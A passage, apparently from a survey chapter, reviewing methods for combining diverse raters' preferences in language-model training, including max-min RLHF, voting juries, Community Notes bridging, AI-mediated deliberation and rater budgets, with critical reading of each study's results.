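Fitting one reward model to pooled comparisons causes many of the faults of standard training, such as its sensitivity to which other responses raters happened to see. Averaging separate reward models avoids these faults if the models are accurate. It also gives each response a single score, so the developer can train the policy in the ordinary way.

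### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose training a policy to maximise

minimum over groups u of (average of r_u(y)) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The average is over the policy's responses, so a policy that is frank half the time and gentle half the time can satisfy this objective. Training has four steps:

1. Sort the raters into groups and train a reward model for each, using the clustering method described earlier.
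2. Have the policy write responses, and calculate each group's average reward.
3. Update the policy to raise the reward of the group with the lowest average, with the usual penalty for drift.
4. Return to step 2, since a different group may now be worst off.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Standard training produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is an easy case because the two preferences are compatible.

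In a larger test, GPT-4 played raters from three pairs of groups with assigned preferences. As the ratio between the groups in one pair went from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy on the smaller group's choices fell from 70.4% to 42%. Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies from a 7-billion-parameter model and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with the original model's on 50 prompts. When GPT-4 judged by the smaller groups' preferences, MaxMin-RLHF's win rate was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than that of standard training on the 10:1 mix.

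However, MaxMin-RLHF was trained on data from equal numbers of raters in each group. Its advantage over standard training on an equal mix was 0.8 to 8 points, which could be chance with so few prompts. The researchers also didn't compare it with a policy trained on the average of the same two reward models, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gains came from the max-min objective or from modelling each group separately.

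To support max-min training, Chakraborty and colleagues prove that standard training falls short of the best policy for a group, and that the gap grows as the group becomes smaller or more unusual. But when groups want incompatible things, any shared policy, including one trained with max-min, falls short of the best policy for at least one of them.

Max-min also has practical drawbacks. *MPO* (2025) points out that training several reward models is expensive and that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable. The result also depends on how the developer divides the raters into groups, because even a tiny group can control the objective if it has the lowest reward. If a group's members answer erratically, its reward model will give every response nearly the same score. The group may then keep the lowest reward whatever the policy does, and training will optimize for noise.

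#### When the worst-off group is also small

The worst-off group may have supplied very little data. If it made 1% of 10,000 comparisons, its reward model is trained on only 100, and the typical error is about ten times as large as with all 10,000. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) addresses this by having all groups share a layer of the reward model, much as low-rank models share components between raters. Each group learns only how to weight the shared features. Training then subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from the estimated rewards and applies max-min as before.

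Two tests compared the methods, one on film reviews and the other on school mathematics problems. In the film test, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority mostly wanted positive ones but also cared about length. In the mathematics test, both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority preferred brief solutions and the minority preferred detailed ones structured around questions. The table shows the minority's average score on a scale from 0 to 1. The last row shows the score max-min achieved when it used the true rewards.

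| Minority's share of the data | Films, MaxMin | Films, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True rewards known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

On films, sharing helped at every minority size, and it also helped the majority, whose score rose from 0.445 to 0.693 with 1% minority data. On mathematics, sharing helped when the minority was small but hurt slightly when it made up 15% or 20% of the data. The mathematics results look noisy, since MaxMin-RLHF did worse with 5% minority data than with 1%.

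A third test used Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations. With a 1% minority, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. Mukherjee and colleagues present this as an improvement for the minority, but it is a clear loss by the max-min standard that both methods optimize, because the lowest group score fell. All the groups in these tests were synthetic.

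#### Setting a floor instead

A milder protection is to maximise the average while keeping everyone above a minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the best policy under this constraint also maximises a weighted average, with extra weight for the people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. If the developer raises the minimum as high as possible, the rule becomes max-min.

The researchers estimated the preferences of 2,387 raters in the Community Alignment dataset and calculated how well different rules would serve them. Maximizing the plain average would leave some raters worse off than if the model picked between responses at random. A floor on each rater's welfare prevents this, but average welfare falls as the floor rises. Most of that fall comes from accommodating a few raters whose preferences can only be met by greatly reducing other raters' welfare. These results come from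 a simplified model of preferences, and the researchers didn't train a language model with the rules.

### Letting a simulated jury choose

Freedman uses voting instead of combining the rewards. For each request, a language model writes several candidate responses, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one that the user sees. The ballots contain only rankings, so the developer doesn't need to put the jurors' rewards on a common scale. But rankings omit how strong each preference is, so a majority with a mild preference can outvote a minority with an intense one.

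Freedman's main voting rule is instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes to those jurors' next choices. She prefers it because near-duplicate responses don't split the vote.

She tested the method with her simulated raters from three centuries. Juries of 30 chose among responses to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft, and she redrew each jury 200 times. She compared instant runoff with Borda's rule, Copeland's rule and plurality, which counts only first choices. When all the jurors came from one century, the same response won most often under all four rules in seven of nine cases. When the jurors came from all three centuries, this was true for only one of the three questions.

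On gender equality and marriage, plurality and instant runoff favoured the response that the sixteenth-century jury liked best, while the other two rules favoured the twentieth-century jury's choice. The simulated sixteenth-century jurors agree with each other much more than the twentieth-century ones, so they probably concentrated their first choices on one response. The winner also depended on which jurors were drawn. On marriage, the most frequent winner under instant runoff won only 41% of the time.

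Freedman set the jurors' values by hand, so the test shows that the voting rule can decide the outcome, but not how often it would with real people. The personal reward models ordered 86% to 91% of pairs correctly after 20 comparisons each, but they used the same six moral features that generated the jurors' answers. Real people's preferences are unlikely to fit a fixed list of features that well.

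Freedman also argues that a jury would be harder to fool than a single reward model, because a bad response would have to win over many jurors. This protection may be limited because the jurors' reward models share components, and an error in one component can mislead the whole jury. The jury also can't choose a response that the language model didn't write, so the candidates have to be varied.

### How the treatment of disagreement changes a trained model

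These tests of max-min and of juries used simulated raters, but Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The responses came from a model without safety training. On average, about three people rated each of the 1,761 responses, and their ratings differed about 85% of the time.

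Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. For emotional awareness, Black participants rated them 44% higher than White participants did, and conservatives 27% higher than liberals did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating, not the size of the difference in ratings.

The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train seven language models on different versions of the ratings, and GPT-4o-mini scored the results. With equal amounts of data from each group, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

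The treatment of disagreement made a larger difference. The table shows the change in toxicity compared with the models before training:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is informative and that developers should preserve it. But the versions probably also differed in size. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 toxicity ratings, while keeping one label per response gives at most 1,761 labels. Requiring full agreement would leave only about 260 responses, because raters often differed. Having less data could explain much of the poor result for full agreement, and perhaps part of the gap between majority votes and keeping every rating.

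Averaging uses about as many labels as a majority vote but does almost as well as keeping every rating, so its result is harder to explain by the number of labels. If three people rate a response 1, 1 and 4, the majority label is 1 and the rounded average is 2, so only the average reflects the third rater's view. The experiment is therefore good evidence against majority votes, but little evidence for preferring individual ratings to their average.

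Finer rating scales also reduced toxicity more, by 0.242 with five categories, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. The researchers made the coarser scales by merging the original five categories. They dropped neutral answers from the two-category version, so it had less data.

Combining two goals also made training less effective at reducing toxicity. Training on toxicity alone reduced it by 0.243, but training on toxicity and emotional awareness together reduced toxicity by only 0.159, with no clear gain in emotional awareness. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, had much weaker effects on the same combined data, reducing toxicity by 0.020.

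None of these results shows which method serves different groups best, because GPT-4o-mini applied one standard of toxicity to every response and the participants didn't judge the trained models.

### Raters who exaggerate

We have assumed so far that raters report what they think, but a rater who knows how the developer combines answers may get a result closer to their own view by misreporting it. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) shows that a rater who thinks the average is too low can raise it by giving a higher rating than they believe is right. Suppose five people rate a request's harmfulness at 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 out of 100, for an average of 40. If the last person reports 100 instead of 60, the average rises to 48, while the median, or middle rating, stays at 40.

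Pairwise comparisons don't remove the problem. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with showing that raters can gain by misreporting when training follows Borda's rule. In the earlier example, 60% of raters rank A over B over C and 40% rank B over C over A. B wins with a Borda score of 0.7, against 0.6 for A. If just over a third of the majority falsely claims to prefer C to B, B's score falls below 0.6 and their favourite, A, wins.

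Voting rules differ in how much a voter can achieve by lying. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) measures this as the number of extra honest votes that would have the same effect. In an example with four candidates and 101 voters, one lie is worth two extra honest votes under Borda's rule but at least 24 under instant runoff. A jury that uses instant runoff to cope with near-duplicates may therefore be more exposed to dishonest raters.

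Other methods remove the incentive to lie. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), each rater has a weight for each feature of a response, and the policy maximises a reward built from the median weight for each feature. Under the paper's assumptions, raters who report their weights directly cannot gain by misreporting them. In practice, the developer has to estimate the weights from comparisons, and Wojtowicz and colleagues describe the guarantee then as approximate.

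*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes charging raters for their reports in a way that makes honesty their best strategy. Each rater assigns a probability to each possible answer to show how much they like it. The idea of charging them comes from auction theory. It would be awkward to apply to crowdworkers, who expect to be paid for their answers.

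Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if raters always choose what they prefer, training on pooled comparisons gives nobody a reason to lie, which seems to contradict the Borda example. In their analysis, the trained model behaves on average as if it picked a rater at random for each request and copied that rater's choice, so a lie can only make the model copy a choice that the lying rater dislikes. But a policy trained with a small drift penalty doesn't preserve the proportions of raters' choices. It produces the leading response almost every time, even when the lead is narrow, so a lie that changes which response comes first can change almost everything the model writes.

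Copying a random rater can also greatly reduce welfare. Suppose 99 raters prefer A by 0.01 and one prefers B by 10. B's average utility is 0.09 higher, but the model would choose A 99% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to the share of welfare such a rule can lose. The loss was limited in their four sets of real preferences, which covered kidney allocation, food donation, dilemmas for self-driving cars and chatbot responses.

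All of this concerns what raters could gain by lying, and gives little evidence of how often they try. A contractor who doesn't know the rule and won't use the model has little reason to lie. The risk is greater when the raters are users or campaigners who care about how the model behaves.

### Matching the rule to the raters' role

Coyne argues that the right way to combine answers depends on whether raters extend the designers' judgement, supply evidence or exercise authority. If they extend the designers' judgement, a majority vote is usually enough, and max-min would be a strange choice because it could give control to the group that most misunderstood the instructions.

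A majority vote also works well when raters judge a question of fact, such as whether a medicine's dosage is correct. If each rater is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of 11 is right 92% of the time. This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem. The gain in accuracy is smaller when raters share misconceptions, and adding more raters with the same misconception doesn't help.

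Recording only the majority view doesn't suit evidence about what a community thinks. A developer who wants to know whether people find a word offensive should record that 60% do, not just that most do.

Coyne treats majority rule as the usual starting point when raters have authority over the model's behaviour. Majority rule is easier to accept when people vote on many issues, since those who lose one vote may win the next. But a group that always prefers gentle replies to frank ones may lose every time. Giving extra weight to the worst-off group addresses this problem. Averaging the raters' rewards addresses it in part, because the average takes into account how much each side loses.

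But Coyne argues that raters have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. A developer who applies max-min to clusters of contractors may protect some tastes that standard training would ignore, but can't claim that the public chose the result.

Coyne therefore recommends separate procedures for separate questions. The designers could settle the model's tone, while a representative group could decide whether it should take positions on political controversies. The developer would still have to combine the results into one model, and they can conflict, as when a reply is accurate but offensive. Coyne accepts that someone must decide how much each quality counts, and suggests asking whether that decision, too, should rest on the designers' judgement, on evidence or on the authority of representatives.

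## Judgements that a group makes together

In the methods described so far, each rater judges alone and the developer combines the answers. Raters can also reach a judgement together, by discussing a response, agreeing on a text or writing the criteria a model should meet. A group split between the frank and the gentle reply about a troubled marriage might agree on a third reply that describes the problem frankly but treats the person gently. But discussion also changes people's opinions, so a joint judgement doesn't measure the ones they started with.

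### Writing a statement that a group will accept

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to write statements for groups of four or five people in the UK. Each person wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower speed limits. The model, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, used these opinions to write candidate statements. Participants then rated their agreement with each statement and its quality, both from 1 to 7.

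The reward model takes the question, one person's written opinion and a candidate statement as input, and predicts how much that person would agree with the statement. The written opinion replaces the past comparisons that low-rank models need, so the system can serve someone who has never rated anything. Participants rated every statement twice, and the researchers left out the ratings of people who contradicted themselves too often.

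For each group, the model writes 16 candidates and the reward model predicts every member's agreement with each one. A formula then combines the predictions u for the members into a single score:

W = (mean of u^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)).

The number α sets how much inequality counts against a statement. At α = 0, W is the average. As α approaches 1, W ranks statements as Nash welfare does, and as α grows without limit, W becomes max-min. Suppose three members' predicted agreement is 6, 6 and 2 for one statement and 4, 4 and 4 for another. The second statement scores 4 at every α. The first scores higher at α = 0 (4.67) and α = 1 (4.16), but lower at α = 2 (3.6).

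In the experiments, the choice among these rules did not reliably change either the average or the lowest rating in a group. Averaging had already raised both. The rules may also have picked the same statement much of the time, because there were only 16 candidates, all from the same model.

Participants preferred their favourite statement from the model to their favourite opinion from another member 65% of the time. On questions that divided a group, the model found a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with in 41% of cases. To check that the statements weren't agreeable platitudes, the researchers sometimes withheld one or two members' opinions from the model without telling anyone. Those members agreed with the resulting statements about half a point less than the others did, but rated their quality about the same.

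### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, extended this into a system they call the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works in rounds of about 15 minutes:

1. Each participant privately writes an opinion.
2. A language model turns the opinions into candidate group statements.
3. A reward model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings.
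4. Participants rank the leading statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
5. Each participant privately criticises the winner. The model writes revised statements, and the group votes again.
6. Participants choose between the winning initial statement and the winning revised one.

An essay on the system, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), explains that rankings replaced the earlier version's scores because adding up scores assumes that strength of feeling is comparable between people and gives them a reason to exaggerate. The essay also reports that the simulated election in step 3 contributed most to how strongly groups endorsed the statements.

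The voting rule is the Schulze method, which picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. Otherwise, it compares chains of majority wins, and a chain is as strong as its narrowest win. In the earlier cycle, 55% of raters prefer A to B, 65% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. B's chain to A through C has a strength of 60%, which beats A's direct win of 55%. B's direct win over C, at 65%, also beats C's chain to B through A, at 55%, so B wins. Near-duplicate statements don't split the vote under this rule.

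Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups. In each group, one randomly chosen member was trained to mediate and promised a bonus for writing the statements that the group liked best. Participants preferred the system's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105) and length affected the ratings, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators were not professionals, and neither they nor the system could revise a statement after criticism.

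In the main experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. People may value a text more after working on it, so the researchers ran a further test in which everyone wrote critiques and then ranked statements from two versions of the model, only one of which had received the critiques. Groups ranked the statements based on critiques higher. This use of critiques is the clearest advantage over Freedman's simulated juries, which can only vote on the responses they are given.

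### What happens to the disagreement

Tessler and colleagues also asked participants to rate their own position privately before and after the session. Group agreement, measured as the share of members on one side minus the share on the other, rose by about 8 percentage points. In a group of five, one person switching to the larger side adds 40 points, so the average change is equivalent to one such switch in every five groups. In one set of groups, the proportion with everyone on the same side rose from 23% to 39%.

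Reading other people's views does not seem to be enough to cause this. Another 372 participants rated each other's opinions without any group statement, and their agreement did not change.

The convergence favoured majorities. The larger side grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the smaller side in 20% to 26%. But the revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than the initial ones did. By a measure based on numerical representations of the text, that weight rose from 29%, which equalled the minority's average share of the group, to 36%. A developer who kept only the final text would see the minority's increased influence but not that people were leaving the minority.

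Some of this movement may be conformity rather than persuasion. But the participants never met and, according to the essay, almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Raters who argue face to face, or in a chat where they can see who is outnumbered, have more reason to go along with the majority.

Conformity removes the independence that makes several raters better than one. If five raters would each be right 70% of the time on their own, but four of them copy the first, the group is unanimous but still right only 70% of the time.

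Unanimous groups are often wrong in practice too. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, analysed 100 online groups that had discussed a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. By one count, 24 groups ended in unanimous agreement, and 13 of those had chosen the wrong cards. Leaving out participants who never posted a message, about a fifth of the total, raises the number of unanimous groups to 57.

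A joint verdict also hides the spread of opinion behind it. Suppose five raters privately score a reply 6, 6, 5, 2 and 1 out of 7, then agree after a discussion to call it acceptable. If their private scores afterwards are 6, 6, 5, 5 and 5, the two critics seem to have changed their minds. If the scores are still 6, 6, 5, 2 and 1, the critics gave way without changing their minds. The verdict is the same either way, so a developer needs private ratings from before and after the discussion to tell the two cases apart. Raters often change their answers even without a discussion, so the developer also needs some people who rate twice without one.

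Agreement may not be the right aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises the scholar Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus can conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas did not want discussion structured towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement as a fair account of a continuing disagreement. Such an endorsement makes sense in a citizens' assembly but complicates training, because a reward model would treat "this describes our disagreement fairly" and "this is the answer I want" as the same kind of approval.

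Larger groups make these problems harder. The essay warns that a system optimised for endorsement by a thousand people might write short, bland statements. It suggests splitting the people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements ten at a time. But if a hundred of the thousand hold a view and are spread evenly, each table will have only one of them, and the view could drop out of most statements at the first stage.

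### Support from people who usually disagree

A developer can look for common ground among raters even if they don't talk to each other. Bridging methods do this by giving more weight to support from people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter), where users add explanatory notes to posts and other users rate whether the notes are helpful.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the algorithm under the feature's original name. It predicts rater u's rating of note n as

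μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n.

Here μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and i_u is how lenient the rater is. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when both are on the same side. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness whatever the rater's viewpoint. The algorithm infers viewpoints from which raters rate the same notes alike. Raters don't have to state their politics, but the data must link each rater's ratings across notes.

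With 1 for a helpful rating and 0 for an unhelpful one, training minimises the sum over all ratings of

(actual − predicted)² + 0.15 · (μ² + i_u² + i_n²) + 0.03 · (f_u² + f_n²).

The penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on f_n, so when only one side has praised a note, the explanation with the smallest penalty is that the note suits that side's viewpoint. X publishes a note if i_n is at least 0.40.

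To see the effect, suppose μ is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient (i_u = 0), and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1. Fitting i_n and f_n to ten ratings of one note gives:

| Who rated the note | Rated it helpful | i_n | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten raters from one side, all in favour | 100% | 0.11 | No |
| Nine from one side in favour, one from the other against | 90% | 0.17 | No |
| Five from each side, with one person against | 90% | 0.52 | Yes |
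| Five from each side, one side in favour and the other against | 50% | 0.17 | No |

A simple vote can't distinguish the second row from the third. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that for notes like the one in the last row, f_n accounts for the split, which leaves i_n small.

The formula corrects for having more raters on one side than the other, but it doesn't require equal support from both. If each side has five raters, i_n depends only on the average approval rate. A note gets 0.43 if four people on each side find it helpful, or if all five on one side and three on the other do. In this example, a note needs an average of 76% to be published, so at least 52% of the less favourable side must find it helpful.

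Wojcik and colleagues compared the new algorithm with the earlier rule, which published notes that at least 84% of raters found helpful. In a survey of Twitter users in December 2021, notes chosen by the earlier rule made people 22% less likely to agree with a misleading post, while those chosen by the new algorithm made them 41% less likely. Democrats rated the new algorithm's notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than the comparison notes, and Republicans about 10 points. However, the researchers had used this survey to choose among several algorithms, which tends to exaggerate the chosen algorithm's performance. In a second survey, in April 2022, notes made people 26% less likely to agree, though this survey also included notes that scored too low for publication.

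After a first fit, the algorithm also drops raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdict less than 66% of the time. This filter and a test of the notes that raters had written themselves together removed about half of all raters and ratings in 2022. The screening keeps careless and malicious raters from influencing the result, but it can also exclude people who often disagree for good reasons.

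A single scale of viewpoints can represent only one division. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X still uses one dimension to avoid fitting noise but expects to add more as the data grow. Until then, a note that divides people by age or country may look like common ground if both political camps have the same mix of ages and countries.

#### Bridging as a reward

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes reinforcement learning from community feedback, which trains language models on this signal. A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a new note. The developer would calculate i_n from these predicted ratings and use it as the reward. People would still rate the finished notes and decide which ones appear.

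The paper is a research agenda and reports no trained model. It describes two ways the method could go wrong. Helpfulness ratings are an imperfect guide to accuracy, so training could produce false notes that persuade both camps. Training could also converge on a bland style that offends nobody, much as critics say of Borda's rule. Li, De and colleagues suggest an additional reward for notes that try a new style or approach, but that reward would need its own safeguards because an unusual note isn't necessarily a good one.

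#### Equal approval from each side

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a stricter standard for answers on controversial topics, called maximum equal approval. As many people as possible on each side should approve of an answer, and the percentage who approve should be the same on each side. To measure this, a developer surveys people on both sides and asks whether the answer fairly includes their perspective, given that it may include others too.

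This question is easier to agree on than whether the answer is right. Opponents and supporters of a policy can both accept a summary of the debate without changing their minds. The question also differs from the one in the Malaysian study, where participants judged whether a response was acceptable to them by any standard they liked.

Requiring equal approval from each side can favour an answer that both sides approve of less. Suppose 70% of each side approves of one answer, while 85% of one side and 75% of the other approve of a second. Strict equality favours the first. Stray also describes the aim as the highest approval that all sides can reach at the same time, which is a max-min rule and favours the second. Under either version, a small faction could control the result if it counted as a side of its own, as in max-min training.

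Stray rejects the simpler idea of training a model to have no effect on people's opinions. Such a model would have to withhold good arguments and relevant facts, since these sometimes change minds.

### Discussion before labelling

Ordinary labelling projects can also use discussion to help raters notice mistakes or clarify what they disagree about. Its main drawback is the time it takes. *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (Khadar, Runningen and colleagues, 2025) reports that raters in one 2018 study spent up to four hours labelling and discussing ten items.

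Khadar and colleagues replaced the other raters with a language model that asks Socratic questions. It prompts a rater to give reasons for a label, defend them and consider alternatives. They tested it on the two tasks from the 2018 study, detecting sarcasm and identifying a relation stated in a text. The second task has correct answers, and raters were right 65% of the time after talking to the model, compared with 49% after live discussion in 2018. On sarcasm, the two methods did equally well. In the new study, 28% of participants became more confident in their labels, while live discussion had left confidence unchanged.

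The two sets of raters took part years apart, and the researchers didn't assign them at random, so the 16-point gap may partly reflect differences between the raters. Higher confidence is useful only when it goes with higher accuracy, and nobody can check accuracy for sarcasm. A private conversation avoids pressure from other raters, but if every rater talks to the same model, its questions may steer them all in the same direction and make their errors correlated.

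Reflection can also prepare people for a group discussion. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, randomly assigned 1,173 people in the United States to one of three seven-minute activities: talking to a chatbot that helped them examine their own views, answering similar questions in writing, or watching an unrelated video. Participants then discussed a policy, such as police use of facial recognition, in groups of three.

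Groups that had used the chatbot had better discussions, as measured by a standard index that covers the reasons people give and their respect for counterarguments. They scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the written reflection groups. A random chatbot group would therefore score higher than a random video group about 59% of the time. The improvement came from groups that had members on both sides of the issue.

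The language model that served as the chatbot also scored the discussions. It could therefore have given higher scores to habits of argument that it had encouraged, although the researchers checked its scores against another model's and a sample of human judgements. The study concerns policy debates and doesn't show whether reflection improves labels. It is relevant to when to collect private ratings, though, because people who used the chatbot mostly changed their opinions while reflecting, and the others changed theirs during the discussion. A rating taken just before the discussion would miss the changes made during reflection.

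### Groups that write the criteria

A group can write the criteria for judging responses instead of judging the responses one at a time. In constitutional AI, the people who write the judging model's principles strongly influence which responses are rewarded in training. Collective Constitutional AI, a method published in 2024, takes its principles from public input.

Online platforms can help a large group find principles that its members share. On Polis, participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. The software clusters people who vote alike and, as Wojcik and colleagues describe, promotes statements that have support in every cluster. This is another form of bridging, which uses separate clusters instead of a continuous scale.

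In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme funded ten teams to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. For *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) interviewed some of the teams and drew on their own exercises with the public. They conclude that the projects shared several largely unspoken assumptions, and they encourage other forms of participation, perhaps organised from outside the technology industry.

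Moats and Ganguly quote a participant's advice that someone facing an unwanted pregnancy should find a person or organisation that "will not push you into anything". A comparison between two replies would have shown only which one the participant preferred. The advice gives a reason, which a developer could turn into a principle and apply to other personal decisions.

People can agree on the wording of a written criterion but disagree about how to apply it. For example, everyone might accept that a model should respect the user's choices but disagree about whether a frank reply about a marriage does so. A developer could test for this by asking the people who wrote a principle to judge privately whether some responses follow it, choosing responses that the principle is supposed to cover. If their judgements differ, they agreed only on the wording. Even when the principles are clear, the developer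 still has to decide how to combine them.

### Language models in place of the group

Mediation software saves work for the mediator, but participants still have to read, write and return for each round, as *Habermolt* (2026) points out. Some researchers have therefore tried replacing the participants with language models.

Shao tested whether simulated groups would reach the same outcomes as real ones. For each of the 100 groups that had discussed the card puzzle, he created one agent per member and gave it that member's initial answer. Of the 45 real groups in which every member had spoken, 51% ended in full agreement. Among their simulated counterparts, the figure was 85% with a model in its ordinary chat mode and 96% with the same model in its reasoning mode.

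Agreement among the agents did not mean they were right. When Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with neutral words, the agents in reasoning mode still agreed in 99% of groups, and in 74% they agreed on a wrong answer. When these agents couldn't see each other's messages, 91% of groups were still unanimous, presumably because copies of one model tend to reason alike. In chat mode, hiding the messages cut agreement from 87% to 31%, so those agents did respond to each other, but they yielded to each other much more readily than people.

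Opinions about policy produce similar problems. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the profiles of 640 fictional Koreans and compared their answers with national surveys. Across demographic groups, the simulated share supporting a position differed from the real share by an average of 29 percentage points. The agents' answers also varied too little. On the original questionnaire, two agents of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for real respondents.

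When six of these agents debated, they answered each other's points, and between 35% and 50% changed sides. But for five of the six models tested, the groups' final positions were nearly the same when each agent could see only its own earlier remarks. Agents built from the records of 498 real participants in a 2017 Korean poll on nuclear power reproduced neither the participants' initial opinions nor how those opinions changed. Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to collect arguments, not to predict what the public would conclude.

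A less drastic substitution is to have AI agents argue on behalf of real people. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested three ways for 746 people in the United States to help divide a budget among AI safety priorities. In the first, an agent interviewed the participant and then represented them in a discussion with other agents. In the second, the participant joined the discussion themselves. In the third, a single AI model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget by itself. On a scale from 1 to 10, average satisfaction was 6.9 for being represented by an agent, 7.6 for taking part directly and 6.1 for the single model.

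The study's headline result is that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation. That figure matches one of the study's three satisfaction measures. The effects reported for the other two imply about 58% and 40%. Participants rated agents and direct participation as similarly fair.

Satisfaction doesn't show whether an agent argued for what its owner would have wanted after hearing the others. Participants changed their own budgets by 15.4 percentage points on average when they took part themselves, compared with 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. An agent may therefore defend a view that its owner would have changed during the discussion.

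Agents also create new inequalities. In 5,947 discussions among agents representing simulated people, Anthis and colleagues varied the agents' instructions and measured how close the final budget came to each person's preference. Agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state exact figures. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, and Claude Opus 5 had more than the other four models. People who know how to instruct an agent, or can afford a better one, could therefore gain influence without having better arguments. In the study with real participants, 80% were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

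The study can't show how agents compare with a group of people, because "direct" participation meant one person talking to four AI agents. When asked to imagine a discussion with other humans instead, half the participants preferred to join it and half preferred to send an agent.

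## How many raters each item needs

A developer can pay for only a limited number of judgements, whether raters judge alone or together. A budget of 1,000 judgements could cover one on each of 1,000 items or ten on each of 100. The better choice depends on what the developer wants to know.

### When one rater per item is best

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer model A's responses to model B's, across all the prompts users might send. Each item is a prompt with one response from each model. K raters judge each of N items, and the developer averages all the judgements, counting a preference for A as 1 and a preference for B as 0.

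Chance affects this average in two ways. A's win rate varies from item to item, with variance σ²_item, and raters who judge the same item give different answers, with average variance σ²_rater. The mean of K answers to one item therefore has a variance of σ²_item + σ²_rater/K. Averaging over N items divides this by N:

variance of the overall mean = (K · σ²_item + σ²_rater) / (NK).

The budget fixes NK, so a larger K only increases the numerator, and the variance is lowest at K = 1. This is because a judgement on a new item averages out differences between items as well as the differences between raters that a second judgement on the same item would average out.

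For example, if A's win rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, σ²_item is 1/12 and σ²_rater is 1/6. With 1,000 judgements, the standard error of A's overall win rate is 1.6 percentage points with one rater per item and 3.2 points with ten. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same formula for a language model that answers each question K times.

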